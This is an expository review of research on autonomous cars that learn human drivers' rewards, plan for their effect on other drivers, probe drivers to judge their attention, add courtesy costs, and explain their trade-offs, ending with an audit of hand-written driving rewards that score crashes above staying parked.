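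One response is to estimate the driver's limitations along with her reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) estimates both people's rewards and how far ahead they plan, considering planning depths between 2.4 and 4.8 seconds. Its data come from 47 people who played a game of overtaking on a three-lane road, where they earned points at a rate that rose with the square of their speed. A driver who brakes hard may not have looked far enough ahead, but a model that assumes perfect foresight will infer that she does not mind hard braking. Separating the two explanations requires situations in which they predict different behaviour, such as a road where the driver can see the obstacle only at the last moment.

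## A car that plans for its effect on human drivers

A reward learned from someone's driving can also predict what she will do when another car cuts in front of her. In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) built a simulated car that uses such predictions. They used Levine and Koltun's method to learn a weighted reward for the human driver, and gave the car its own reward. For every plan it considers, the car predicts how the human would respond and scores the outcome by its own reward.

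Earlier planners mostly predicted where other cars would go and kept out of their way. This is physically safe but makes a car overly cautious. If the planner assumes the driver in the next lane will hold her speed, and the gap in front of her is slightly too short, the car has to wait or merge behind her. But she might slow down if she sees the car edging over. In a poster by Sadigh and colleagues, a car that treats the human driver as a moving obstacle merges behind her, while one that anticipates her braking merges ahead.

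One scene in *world.py*, a file in the group's public code, has a switch that sets whether the planner predicts the human's response or only extrapolates her path. The weights in the car's reward are the same in both settings. A car can therefore become more assertive because its model of the other driver has changed, even if its weights have not.

### From a game to a leader and a follower

At each step the robot car chooses its steering and acceleration, u_R, the human chooses hers, u_H, and the joint dynamics turn the current state of both cars, x, into the next one:

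x′ = f(x, u_R, u_H).

The car and the human driver each have a reward that depends on what both of them do, so their interaction is a game, and neither knows the other's reward. In her doctoral dissertation, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, Sadigh (2017) gives two reasons for not solving this game directly. She knew of no method that could solve it for continuous states and actions. And people do not change lanes by computing a Nash equilibrium, the usual solution, which is a pair of policies that neither player could improve on alone. There may also be several equilibria, with no obvious way to choose between them.

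The researchers simplified the game in four ways. The car uses a single human reward, learned beforehand, and treats it as correct. It plans only a short distance into the future. The human responds as well as she can to the car's plan, but she does not try to influence the car in return. Over the short planning period, she can also foresee what the car will do. Game theorists call this a leader-follower or Stackelberg game. Writing R_H and R_R for the two returns, the human's response to a plan u_R is

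u_H\*(x, u_R) = argmax R_H(x, u_R, u_H), over all u_H,

and the car's best plan is

u_R\* = argmax R_R(x, u_R, u_H\*(x, u_R)), over all u_R.

The autonomous car controls itself directly and the human's car indirectly. It always has the advantage of moving first, because the model leaves out the possibility that the human driver will hold her speed to make the autonomous car back off. Sadigh acknowledges that the model would not work in adversarial situations but expects it to be good enough for everyday driving.

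The car carries out only the first step of its plan, then observes where both cars are and plans again, a procedure known as model predictive control. This partly protects it from wrong predictions. If the human does not brake as predicted, the next plan starts from her actual speed, but the car still uses the same reward to predict what she will do next.

### An optimisation inside an optimisation

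Suppose the car chooses the gap g, in metres, that it leaves when it merges in front of a driver, and she chooses how much to slow down, b, in metres per second. She would rather not slow down at all, but she also wants to slow by 1 metre per second for every metre by which the gap falls short of 12. With weights of 1 and 3 on these two aims, her reward is

R_H = −b² − 3(b − (12 − g))²,

and her best response is b\* = 0.75(12 − g). Let the car's reward be

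R_R = −(g − 10)² + cb,

which means that the car does best with a gap of 10 metres, apart from a bonus of c for each metre per second the human loses. When c is 0, the car leaves 10 metres and she slows by 1.5. When c is 8, it leaves 7 metres and she slows by 3.75. A car that took her speed as given would leave 10 metres whatever the value of c, because it would expect every gap to have the same effect on her, namely none.

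With many steps of steering and acceleration, the planner cannot solve for the response by hand. It improves its plan gradually, using the gradient

dR_R/du_R = ∂R_R/∂u_R + (∂R_R/∂u_H)(∂u_H\*/∂u_R).

The last factor describes how the human's response changes when the car's plan changes. It is hard to obtain because u_H\* is itself the result of an optimisation. But at her best response the gradient of R_H with respect to her own actions is zero, and it has to remain zero as the car varies its plan. Differentiating that condition gives

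∂u_H\*/∂u_R = −[∂²R_H/∂u_H²]⁻¹ ∂²R_H/∂u_H∂u_R.

In the example, the two second derivatives are −8 and −6, so the formula gives −0.75, which means each extra metre of gap reduces her slowing by 0.75 metres per second. A planner that treats her as a moving obstacle in effect sets this factor to zero.

The car searches for a plan using a standard method called L-BFGS, which finds a nearby peak of the return and may miss a higher one elsewhere. Sadigh describes the search as close to real time with one human driver. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (2017) notes that richer models of people make it harder to plan fast enough, and especially to escape from poor local solutions. The car is a reward maximiser in a fairly literal sense, because it uses an explicit reward while driving, but it maximises that reward only locally and for a short period ahead.

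### Merging ahead, blocking lanes and backing up

To see whether the car could have a chosen effect on the human driver, the researchers tested it with two different rewards in each of three scenes. The ordinary reward was much like the one they had learned for the human, with terms for avoiding collisions and keeping up speed. The other added a term for something the human does.

On a motorway, the extra term in the car's reward penalised the square of the human driver's speed. The car moved over in front of her because the planner predicted that she would brake. In another scene, the car started ahead of her in the same lane, and the term rewarded the car for her being further left, or further right. The car placed itself across two lanes so that she would go into the third. At a junction, where the term rewarded the car if she crossed first, the car backed up slightly. Nobody had programmed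 these manoeuvres or told the car how to signal. The planner chose to back up only because it predicted that the human's best response would be to go, although the movement may look like a polite gesture.

The car can drive assertively without the extra terms. When the researchers simply gave it a destination to reach quickly, it also merged in front of the human, because her braking would let it get there sooner.

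Ten people who had held a licence for at least two years then drove the human's car in a two-dimensional simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. With the extra term in the car's reward, they drove more slowly on the motorway (F(1, 160) = 228.54, p < 0.0001). In the scene with blocked lanes, they moved further left or right depending on the version of the term (F(2, 227) = 55.58, p < 0.0001), and more of them crossed the junction first (χ²(1, 129) = 106.41, p < 0.0001). Chance is a very unlikely explanation for these results in the simulator, but they come from repeated drives by the same ten people, so they are weaker evidence about drivers in general.

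On the motorway, the real drivers slowed down less neatly than a simulated driver who followed the learned reward exactly. The car got the details of their response somewhat wrong, but it correctly predicted that they would brake, which was all its plan required.

### The weights in the public code

*world.py* contains two sets of weights for the basic driving reward. The code uses the first set, which has round numbers and the comment "Simple model". The second set is on an inactive line below it.

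| Feature | Weight in use | Inactive weight | Inactive weight ÷ 0.959 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being near the middle of a lane | 1 | 0.959 | 1 |
| Being near the edge of the road | −50 | −46.271 | −48.2 |
| Being on the road | 10 | 9.015 | 9.4 |
| Speed | 10 | 8.531 | 8.9 |
| Being close to another car | −60 | −57.604 | −60.1 |

The inactive numbers look like the output of an algorithm. The file also has a scene named after inverse reinforcement learning, in which a person drives among seven automated cars, much as Sadigh describes collecting demonstrations. But no comment identifies the inactive numbers as learned. Someone could have tidied them to get the round numbers, or chosen the round numbers independently.

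Dividing the second set by 0.959 makes the lane weights equal. The two sets are then nearly the same, except that speed counts about a tenth less in the second. The speed feature measures the squared difference from a target. If the target is 1, in the simulator's units, a complete stop loses 10 points per step with the first set's round weights. Being as close as possible to another car loses 60, provided the bell-shaped curve for closeness peaks at 1. Stopping for a step is then worthwhile if it reduces closeness by more than a sixth of its maximum. With the second set the threshold is 0.15 of the maximum, so that driver gives way a little more readily.

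The file uses the round weights for both the robot car's basic reward and the human's predicted reward. As published, it therefore gives the car a hard-coded model of the human, although the papers describe a learned one.

In the scene where the car tries to slow the human down, the code multiplies the penalty on her squared speed by 300. Slowing her from 1 to 0.5 therefore reduces the penalty by 300 × (1 − 0.25) = 225 points per step, almost four times the largest penalty for being close to her. A car with that reward would drive very close to her if that made her brake. The weight is suitable for demonstrating that a car can influence a human driver, but it would be alarming on a road.

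### Nudging to find out who is paying attention

A single learned reward cannot be right for every driver. Someone looking at her phone may not brake when a car moves in front of her, and a car that counts on her braking could cause a crash. In *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016), the car keeps a probability for each kind of driver she might be, and it updates these probabilities as it watches her. If b(k) is the probability that she is of kind k, the update is

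new b(k) ∝ b(k) · P(u_H | x, u_R, k).

The last factor is the probability that a driver of kind k would act as she did. This probability again rises exponentially with the action's return under k's reward.

The researchers modelled two kinds of driver, attentive and distracted. They started with a learned reward and changed the weight on avoiding collisions by hand, making it lower for the distracted driver. This is an odd way to describe distraction, because a person playing with her phone wants to avoid a crash as much as other drivers do but hasn't seen the other car. The two explanations predict similar behaviour while she is looking down. Once she looks up, a driver with a low collision weight would carry on, while a distracted one would brake hard.

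In the gap example, the attentive driver still has a weight of 3 on responding to a short gap, and the distracted driver has a weight of 1/3. If the car leaves a gap of g metres, the attentive driver slows by 0.75(12 − g) and the distracted one by 0.25(12 − g). At 12 metres, neither slows down and the car learns nothing. At 8 metres, the attentive driver slows by 3 and the distracted one by 1, so the car can begin to tell them apart. Passive observation often resembles the 12-metre case, because a car that keeps its distance gives attentive and distracted people no reason to behave differently.

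To make the car seek out informative situations, the researchers put information into the reward:

r = H(b) − H(new b) + λ · r_goal.

H is entropy, which measures the car's uncertainty about the driver, and r_goal is the ordinary driving reward. Suppose the car assigns equal probability to the driver being attentive or distracted. At a gap of 8 metres, an attentive driver visibly brakes nine times out of ten and a distracted one once out of ten. Whether or not she brakes, the car will then assign 90% probability to one of the two kinds. Its entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.33, a gain of about 0.37. At 12 metres the gain is zero.

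A perfectly rational agent would not need this term, as the earlier example of waiting a second before merging showed. It would calculate the value of information directly, but that requires solving a partially observable Markov decision process, a planning problem in which part of the state is hidden, and this takes too much computation for a moving car. The extra term avoids this calculation, but the car may then probe a driver even when what it learns would not change what it does next. Sadigh and colleagues chose λ by experiment.

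The resulting car nudged into the human driver's lane, braked in front of her or crept into a junction, then reacted to what she did. When the driver was distracted, it returned to its own lane, braked less sharply, or backed up to let her pass. Eight people aged 21 to 26 took part in the user study. Each drove both attentively and while playing a phone game, alongside a car that probed them and alongside one that only observed.

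Averaged over the car that probed and the car that only watched, the estimated probability that a driver was attentive was 0.66 for attentive drivers and 0.34 for distracted ones. The probing car's estimates were more accurate for both groups (interaction F = 1444.8). An average of 0.66 gives little certainty for deciding whether to merge, although it includes estimates from the car that only watched and from the early moments of each drive.

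Sadigh's dissertation describes a variant in which the car tries to find out whether a driver beside it wants to change lanes. It slows down and shifts away from her to see whether she starts to move over. She merges sooner as a result, and an observer would probably call the car considerate, although nothing in its reward favours helping her.

Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018) combined the two lines of work in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*. They found that active estimation also made the car more efficient, which matters because knowing a driver's style is useful only if it helps the car drive better. *Generalized Information Gathering Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) calls the general advantage of seeking information uncontroversial. But in its experiments, the agent's model has the right structure and only the parameters are unknown, which nobody can guarantee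 for a model of a human driver.

Computation is another limitation. Ji, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Internal State Estimation in Groups via Active Information Gathering*, describe the nested optimisation as a major burden even with one person. They replaced the inner optimisation with a neural network that predicts how people walk from three personality traits. Their simulated robot could then probe tens of people at once. Probing reduced the error in the estimated traits by 29.2% compared with passive observation.

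Sadigh and colleagues did not test whether people accept the car's probing. They point out that a defensive driver might become aggressive when a car provokes her, but their model assumes that her driving style stays fixed. Sadigh also reports that with the nominal reward, which traded safety against progress to a goal, the car sometimes came dangerously close to the human driver, collided with her or left the road. Better information about the driver does not fix this problem if the reward gives too little weight to collisions.

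### Charging the car for the inconvenience it causes

A car that can predict when people will give way can also take advantage of them. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018) make this objection in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, and cite both 2016 papers as examples of cars that cut people off or inch forward at junctions. Anca Dragan worked on all three papers. Sun and colleagues argue that selfish objectives did little harm when planners only kept out of the way, but that the objective matters more as prediction improves.

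Their remedy is an extra cost for the inconvenience the car causes:

C = C_self + λ_c · max(0, C_H − C_alt).

C_H is the human's cost given what the car does, and C_alt is the lowest cost she could have had in some alternative situation. Adding C_H alone would also penalise the car for delays it didn't cause. The car is not rewarded for making her better off than in the alternative, because Sun and colleagues assume that people mind a loss more than they value an equal gain.

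In the gap example, the alternative can be a road without the car, where the human's cost is zero. With the car, her cost at her best response is 0.75(12 − g)². A selfish car with no bonus for slowing her leaves 10 metres, and she slows by 1.5 metres per second. If λ_c is 4, the car leaves 11.5 metres and she slows by 0.375 metres per second. In simulations by Sun and colleagues, larger values of λ_c also made the car leave more space. A courteous car merged behind the human when she was going slightly faster, and one turning left waited in the junction for her to pass.

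The choice of alternative matters as much as the weight. The researchers considered three: the car is absent, the car does everything it can to help the human driver, or the car carries on as it was. In one scene, a human wants to turn right into the path of a car coming from her left. Under either of the first two alternatives, she could have gone immediately, so a courteous car slows down for her. Under the third, she would have had to wait anyway, so the car goes first and its courtesy cost is zero. Each version could reasonably be called courteous. Carrying on is a natural standard when the car has right of way, but if the car is already driving aggressively, that behaviour becomes the baseline.

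A robot car that is courteous to one driver can inconvenience another. In a scene with a third car, a high courtesy weight λ_c made the robot car back up to block that car so that the human driver could get through undisturbed. The cost function did not include the third car's inconvenience.

Sun and colleagues also tested whether people drive this way. They took 153 lane changes from recordings of Interstate 80 and fitted two cost functions to 100 of them, one with the courtesy feature and one without. They then compared the paths each function produced with the human paths in the other 53. The paths with courtesy were closer to the human ones and left larger gaps for the driver behind. The result on those 53 matters most because an additional feature would improve the fit to the first 100 in any case.

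Adding the courtesy feature also changed the other fitted weights. With the weight on reaching the target lane fixed at 1, the weight on keeping to the target speed fell from 20,800 to 196, and the weight on jerk (abrupt changes in acceleration) rose from 580 to 67,000.

A courteous car also has to predict people's responses. It uses the same leader-follower model as the selfish car, because it cannot avoid making someone brake unless it can predict when she will. Planning for its effects on people helps a car pursue whatever objective it has. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, a later overview of the Sadigh group's work, describes the aim as influencing people toward safer outcomes. But someone still has to choose λ_c, the weight on courtesy. Sun and colleagues call this difficult and doubt that copying human drivers would settle it, since people may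 not be as courteous as we would like cars to be.

### Drivers who learn not to yield

The leader-follower model predicts that a driver will respond the same way the twentieth time a car cuts in as the first. Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, tested this by having people meet such a car 36 times, 12 times each on a motorway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. The car's reward at each step was minus the human's speed, with a penalty of 10 for a collision. Participants earned points for making progress and staying on the road, and lost 100 for a collision. The car's planning treated these points as the participants' reward.

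Forty-five people watched the start of each encounter online and chose from a menu whether to yield or pass. Another ten drove in a simulator. The online participants passed the car more often in their last encounter than in their first (Z = −5.798, p < 0.001). The change was clear on the motorway and at the intersection but not at the roundabout (p = 0.248), where they had rarely yielded to begin with. The ten drivers also got further along the road by the end (t(29) = −5.952, p < 0.001), and this held in all three settings. They had practised without the other car until they reached expert scores, so they were probably not just improving at the simulator.

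These conditions made it hard for the car's influence to last. The car's only aim was to slow people down without crashing, and they lost points whenever it succeeded, so they had good reason to look for a way round it. People might go on cooperating with a car that sometimes lets them in. But the study shows that a car's own behaviour can make its fixed model of the human wrong, which is also a safety problem. A car that merges into a small gap because drivers have always braked is in danger once they have learned to accelerate instead.

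Sagheb and colleagues propose that the car should treat the human's strategy as a hidden part of the state that changes in response to the car's past actions. A merge may then make later encounters harder for the car by teaching the driver to close the gap next time. They tested this approach with 11 people who interacted with a drone and 20 who drove a simulated car beside an autonomous one. Over more than 25 encounters, the approach maintained its influence on people better than existing methods did.

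Whether drivers should welcome a car's influence on them depends on the car's reward. Sagheb and colleagues say a robot influences a person when its actions change her behaviour and raise the robot's expected return, so she need not benefit.

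## What people infer from watching a car's choices

People cannot see a car's reward, but they form opinions about it from how the car drives. In *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025), one participant described the automated cars at a simulated on-ramp as "aggressive, reckless" and let them go ahead, while other participants sped up to merge in front of them. No participant said the other cars' behaviour had left their own driving unchanged.

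Huang and colleagues tested whether people can accurately judge a car's trade-offs by watching it drive. They wanted passengers to be able to predict what the car would do in traffic they had never seen it handle, and argued that this requires a feel for those trade-offs but not the ability to write them down. The passenger's task reverses the usual roles in inverse reinforcement learning, since a person watches a machine and estimates its reward.

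### Situations that reveal a trade-off

Suppose an observer thinks a car's ratio of proximity penalty to delay penalty is equally likely to be 4 or 10. On an empty road, a car with either ratio would drive the same way, so after an hour of watching she still considers the two equally likely. In the earlier merge, where the choice changes at a ratio of 8, a car with a ratio of 4 goes ahead and a car with a ratio of 10 goes behind, so she can identify the ratio by watching a single merge.

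She would learn nothing from the same merge if she were deciding between ratios of 4 and 6, because a car with either ratio would go ahead. To learn more, she has to see the car in different gaps. If it merges ahead when doing so saves four seconds, the ratio is below 8. If it merges behind when going ahead would have saved only one second, the ratio is above 2.

*Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2024) gives a similar example with a delivery robot. The robot takes two extra steps to avoid a patch of mud, so the penalty for mud must be at least as large as the penalty for two steps. In another layout, the detour would take four extra steps and the robot drives through the mud, so the penalty for mud must be no larger than the penalty for four steps.

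The simulated highway in Huang and colleagues' experiment has three lanes and one other car, and the robot car always starts in the middle lane. Three kinds of situation force the robot car to make a trade-off.

| Situation | Where the other car starts | What the robot car can do |
|---|---|---|
| Merging | In the right lane, where the robot car has to go | Speed up and merge ahead, or slow down and merge behind |
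| Braking | In front, in the same lane | Stay behind, or change lanes to pass |
| Tailgating | Behind, in the same lane | Change lanes, or speed up to keep a safe distance |

In most of the 21,216 situations, the car reaches its goal without having to deal with the other car. A passenger who sees only ordinary drives may therefore wait a long time for a useful example.

### Reading a weight of −64

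Showing passengers the weights would not help much, because a weight's effect also depends on the scale of its feature. The weight of −64 on closeness, for example, makes Huang and colleagues' car look more timid than it is.

Over a whole trajectory, the other four features run only from 0 to 1, so with their small weights they can cost the car at most 0.1 + 1 + 0.1 + 0.5 = 1.7 in total. Closeness has a different scale. It is a bell-shaped curve added up over the time steps, so when the other car is d standard deviations away, the penalty for one step is

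64 · exp(−d²/2).

At d = 0 the penalty is 64, far more than the other features could ever subtract from the reward. It falls to about 1.7 at d = 2.7 and about 0.02 at d = 4. The car will therefore do almost anything to avoid hitting its neighbour, but a neighbour four standard deviations away hardly affects its choices.

If the weight were −640, the distance at which the penalty for one step is 1.7 would rise by about a quarter, from 2.7 to 3.4 standard deviations. Making the bell curve twice as wide would double that distance in metres without changing any weight. A passenger would need to know both the five weights and the curve's width in metres to tell whether the car is timid.

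### Exact and approximate observers

Huang and colleagues wrote a program that chooses which situations to show people. It simulates a learner who considers many candidate sets of weights, all equally probable at first, and updates their probabilities after each example:

P(θ | examples) ∝ P(θ) · P(ξ₁ | θ) · P(ξ₂ | θ) · …

Here ξ₁ and ξ₂ are the trajectories the learner has watched, and P(ξ | θ) is the probability she would assign to a trajectory if the car had weights θ. The program picks situations one at a time, each time choosing the one that most raises the probability of the correct weights. It stops after ten examples or when no further example helps. The simulated learner already knows which features matter, but a real passenger might not.

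An exact learner sets P(ξ | θ) to 1 if the trajectory ξ is the best one under the weights θ, and to 0 otherwise. She therefore rules out any weights that would have produced even a slightly different path. The program found a situation in which every wrong set of weights would have produced a different path, so one example was enough to teach her.

No real observer could tell that a car had passed a few centimetres further away than a different set of weights would have required. The researchers therefore also defined approximate learners, who consider how far the observed path is from the best path under θ. One type rules out θ only if this distance exceeds a threshold. The other treats θ as less probable as the distance grows, but never rules it out. For each type, the researchers measured distance in three ways: by the difference in return, by the average physical distance between the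 paths, or by whether both paths follow the same strategy, such as merging ahead. The two types are equivalent when distance is measured by strategy, so there are five different models rather than six.

The model of an observer who adjusts probabilities according to the difference in return is mathematically the same as the maximum-entropy model of a driver, but the noise comes from the observer's judgement instead of the driver's behaviour.

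Huang and colleagues chose the models' thresholds without fitting them to human judgements. They tried powers of ten and kept the value that made the program show the largest number of different examples, as long as the examples after the first raised the probability of the correct weights by at least 0.1. The models are therefore reasonable guesses about how people learn, and the experiment was their first test.

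### Predicting the car in new traffic

The researchers recruited 191 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and divided them into six groups. Five groups watched examples chosen for the approximate learners, and the sixth watched the single example chosen for the exact learner. Thirty people failed an attention check, which left 161.

Participants then saw six new situations, one for each strategy in the table. In each, they picked which of four trajectories best matched the car's driving style and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. Each answer scored its confidence rating, positive if correct and negative if wrong.

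The group with the best scores had seen examples chosen for the learner who rules out weights by physical distance. It did better than the group shown the exact learner's example (p = 0.025), which is some evidence that a teacher should allow for people's imprecision. But Huang and colleagues chose this model for the comparison because it had done best, which biases the result in its favour, and most of the other approximate models did little better than the exact one. The exact learner's group had also seen only one of the six strategies.

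To test whether choosing examples helps, the researchers showed eight random situations to another 33 people and kept the data from 28 of them. The best group scored higher than this group, but not significantly so (p = 0.23).

The number of examples a group had seen made no difference (r = 0.03). The strategies the examples showed mattered more. People who had seen the car merge ahead but never behind tended to think it would always merge ahead, and they were worse at predicting that it would merge behind than people who had seen no merges.

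The researchers used this observation to define a count of helpful examples. For each strategy, the count was the number of examples of it that a group had seen or, if there were none, the negative of the number of examples of the opposite strategy. A group that had seen three merges ahead and none behind would have a count of 3 for merging ahead and −3 for merging behind. The count correlated strongly with people's scores (r = 0.83), although they devised it after seeing the pattern in the same data.

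They then changed the program to add examples until it had shown every strategy, once further examples would barely raise the probability of the correct weights. In a new study that kept 53 of its 63 participants, the best approximate model with this addition did beat the random examples (p = 0.049), but random examples that covered every strategy did not (p = 0.159).

The evidence for the improved program is thin. As Huang and colleagues acknowledge, they did not correct the result of 0.049 for the number of comparisons they made, and it would not survive much correction. They also report a marginal overall benefit from covering every strategy (p = 0.07). (They give this as F(1, 107) = 1.82, which would mean a p of about 0.18. The figure of 0.07 is right if 1.82 is a t statistic.)

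### Inferring a reward or copying a habit

Someone estimating the weights after seeing a car merge ahead would conclude that the ratio is below 8. She would still expect the car to go behind when going ahead saves too little time. Someone who expects the car to repeat what it did last time is closer to learning a policy than a reward. Huang and colleagues suggest that people may copy the policy directly, or use features that the researchers left out. People may also decide which strategy the car will use before they think about the details.

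*Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, a Carnegie Mellon University thesis (Narayan, 2025), supports the opposite view. Narayan taught 39 people to predict the behaviour of two simple robots on a grid and asked 25 of them to explain their predictions. Fifteen of the 25 mostly talked about trade-offs, such as whether a reward was worth a longer route. Only two mostly imitated what they had seen. One participant wrote, "I simply followed the demonstration I was given previously". The people who reasoned about trade-offs also predicted the robots better than most of the others.

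The tasks may explain much of the difference. Narayan's grids had only a few features, and the lessons included tests with feedback, so participants could find out if they had wrongly assumed that a robot would always avoid some square. The explanations also show only that people thought about costs, not that they estimated them correctly. Asking people to explain themselves, or to correct a robot's mistakes, did not significantly improve their predictions, but the study had so few participants that it could easily have missed an effect.

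Lee and colleagues provide stronger evidence that feedback helps. They taught 206 people in three groups. The first saw only demonstrations, the second had demonstrations and tests, and the third had both, plus extra lessons for anyone who failed a test. The median total of demonstrations and tests was the same in all three groups. The researchers measured how much reward the robot would lose by following a participant's prediction instead of its own best path. The average loss was 0.42 with demonstrations alone and 0.24 with tests and extra lessons added, a reduction of 43% (p = 0.027). Most of the improvement was on the harder of the two tasks.

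However, the three groups gave similar ratings when asked whether they understood the robot, even though the people who had only watched demonstrations made worse predictions. A passenger who has watched a car for a week may be in the same position as those people.

### The style people drive and the style they want

Even a passenger who understands a car's trade-offs may not want it to drive as she does. For *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (2018), Basu, Yang and colleagues asked 15 students to drive a simulated 9.6-mile route. At a later session, they rode through parts of the route in automated cars with four driving styles: aggressive, defensive, another participant's and their own. The researchers changed the scenery and smoothed the jitter in the steering so that the students would not recognise their own driving.

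The participants preferred a more defensive style than their own (p = 0.012). The test treated about 60 choices by the same 15 people as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. When a slow car ahead forced a lane change, however, people on average chose a more aggressive style than their own. Making every learned style a little more cautious would therefore not give passengers what they want.

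On each task, between 80% and 93% of participants preferred the driving style they thought was closest to their own, but between 46% and 67% failed to identify their own style. Participants who thought they drove more defensively tended to prefer more defensive cars (r = 0.86), but their view of their own driving matched how they had actually driven much less closely (r = 0.40). One participant complained that a car had left more room than she would have, although it was replaying her own lane change. People may call a style their own partly because they like it.

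*100 Drivers, 2200 km (2024)*, a study of driving on real roads, found that drivers tend to think of themselves as normal and that aggressive drivers usually do not realise they are aggressive.

This is a problem for learning a car's objective from demonstrations. Even if Levine and Koltun's method found a reward that reproduced a woman's driving perfectly, it might be the wrong reward for a car that carries her as a passenger. She cannot easily demonstrate the style she wants, because when she drives she uses her own. Basu and colleagues conclude that a car will need other kinds of guidance from its users. However, their participants could choose among only four styles, in a simulator that did not move, so the experiment does not show exactly what style they wanted.

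### Putting the trade-off into words

A robot can describe a trade-off to people instead of leaving them to work it out from examples. Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020), in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, designed explanations for a delivery robot that balances travel time, collisions and intrusion into private areas of a building. For each aim, the program looks for an alternative plan that does better on that aim and that no other plan beats in every respect. It then fills in a template with what the robot would gain and lose by using the alternative, and a statement that the gain "is not worth" the loss.

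For the car with penalties of 10 and 1, such an explanation would be that merging ahead would save four seconds but raise proximity from 0.1 to 0.6, and that the time saved is not worth the extra closeness. An observer could also learn from the merge itself that the ratio is above 8, but without the explanation she would have to work out what else the car could have done and how that would have changed its time and proximity.

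Sukkerd and colleagues tested their explanations on 99 people online. Each participant received a list of prices, such as $1 per second of travel time, and had to judge whether the robot's plan was the best available at those prices. Everyone saw the plan and its expected time, collisions and intrusiveness, and about half also saw the explanations. The explanations multiplied the odds of a correct judgement by 3.8.

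According to the fitted model, when the robot's priorities matched the participant's, a typical participant judged correctly about 68% of the time without explanations and 89% with them. When the priorities differed, the figures were about 44% and 75%. Participants were just as confident when judging these robots, even though they were less accurate.

The task was easier in one respect than it would be in a car, because participants knew exactly how much each second and each collision counted. A passenger would have to decide for herself whether saving four seconds justifies the extra closeness. The method also needs a planner whose objective has separate terms that can be compared. A policy that imitates human driving without a reward has no such terms, so the template would have no trade-off to describe.

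Two studies from 2026 used words to help people correct a robot's objective. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) had 12 people guide a real robot arm by hand as it carried a mug. The arm had to keep the mug upright and near the table, and stay away from a laptop and people. In each trial, the robot's reward was wrong about one of these features. Before the person gave new demonstrations, the robot either named the feature it was uncertain about, showed how it would currently do the task, or gave no guidance.

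After watching the robot, people often misidentified the feature that was wrong. When the robot named the feature, nearly all said they had emphasised it. The learned reward improved only in that condition and got slightly worse in the other two. Much of this advantage came from the learning algorithm, which assumed in that condition that the new demonstrations were mainly about the named feature. When the researchers made the same assumption in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. Five people preferred the explanation, and five preferred watching the robot because it gave them a specific path to correct.

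Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, asked people to choose between pairs of trajectories instead, so nobody had to demonstrate a style they did not have. Twelve people answered ten such questions per task. Naming the uncertain feature beforehand improved the learned reward (p < 0.001) and made the task feel easier to participants. However, the researchers had told participants what the robot should prioritise, so the study did not test whether people can express their own preferences.

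Focusing on a single feature also had a drawback. In simulations where only one feature was uncertain, the explanations helped at first, but the learned reward began to get worse with more questions. The simulated person considered only the named feature when answering, so her choices did not show how much it should count against the others. Some real participants noticed this difficulty. One was unsure how much priority to give the named feature, and another said she "liked balancing" the features herself.

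## Hand-written driving rewards that accept too many crashes

Engineers who write a driving reward by hand must decide how many points to deduct for a crash. Knox and colleagues examined such decisions in 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, 13 of them from leading robotics and machine learning venues. They studied ten of the papers closely. Only one of these fully described its reward, its discount factor, the length of its time steps and the events that end a drive, so they wrote to the authors for the missing details.

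They made eight checks, most of which need only the formula and some arithmetic. Four can show that a reward is faulty. These test whether it ranks drives as people would, how much crash risk it tolerates, whether it rewards a manner of driving instead of results, and whether it contains loopholes. The other four look for warning signs: missing features, overlapping features, trial-and-error tuning, and an incomplete description.

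### A crash halfway or a parked car

The ranking check compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Knox and colleagues assume that everyone would prefer the parked car. They could estimate both returns for nine of the ten rewards, and seven of those gave the crash a higher return. The table shows five of the nine.

| Task | Crash halfway | Parked | Completed drive |
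|---|---|---|---|
| City driving in the CARLA simulator (2017) | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Roundabout (2019) | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| City driving with a motion planner (2020) | 174.8 | −3,711.2 | 549.6 |
| Junction with a clear view (2018) | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd (2019) | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 |

The first reward comes from the paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. It gives the car 1 point per metre of progress and subtracts 0.00002 points for a crash that wrecks it completely, which is what the car earns by moving a fiftieth of a millimetre. It subtracts another 2 points if the car ends up in the wrong lane. The car has earned 500 points by the middle of a one-kilometre route, so these penalties hardly reduce its total.

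On the roundabout, the reward subtracts 10 points for a collision and adds 5 points for each step at the best speed. Each step lasts a tenth of a second, so a car driving at that speed makes up for a collision in 0.2 seconds. In the third task, the parked car does badly because it loses points every second for being below its target speed.

These returns depend on assumptions about speed, route length and time limits, and Knox and colleagues left out discounting. They expect other reasonable assumptions to give the same overall result. For the CARLA reward, at least, the crash would earn a higher return than parking on a route of any length. One of the seven rewards that failed was for a racing game, and they say nobody should judge that reward by the standards of real roads.

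*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a related measure of how well a reward agrees with a person's preferences between sets of trajectories. It warns that the result may mislead designers if people's stated preferences do not reflect what they believe.

### How many kilometres per crash

A reward can rank a crash below parking and still tolerate far too many crashes. To find out how many, Knox and colleagues look for the probability of success, p, at which driving and parking have the same expected return:

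G(parked) = p · G(completed) + (1 − p) · G(crash).

Suppose a car earns 10 points per kilometre, loses 100 for a crash and gets nothing for staying parked. Ten kilometres of driving earns enough points to offset one crash, so driving scores better than parking, on average, if the car crashes less than once every 10 kilometres. On a one-kilometre route where any crash happens halfway, the car breaks even when it completes about 90.5% of its drives, or 9.5 drives for each crash.

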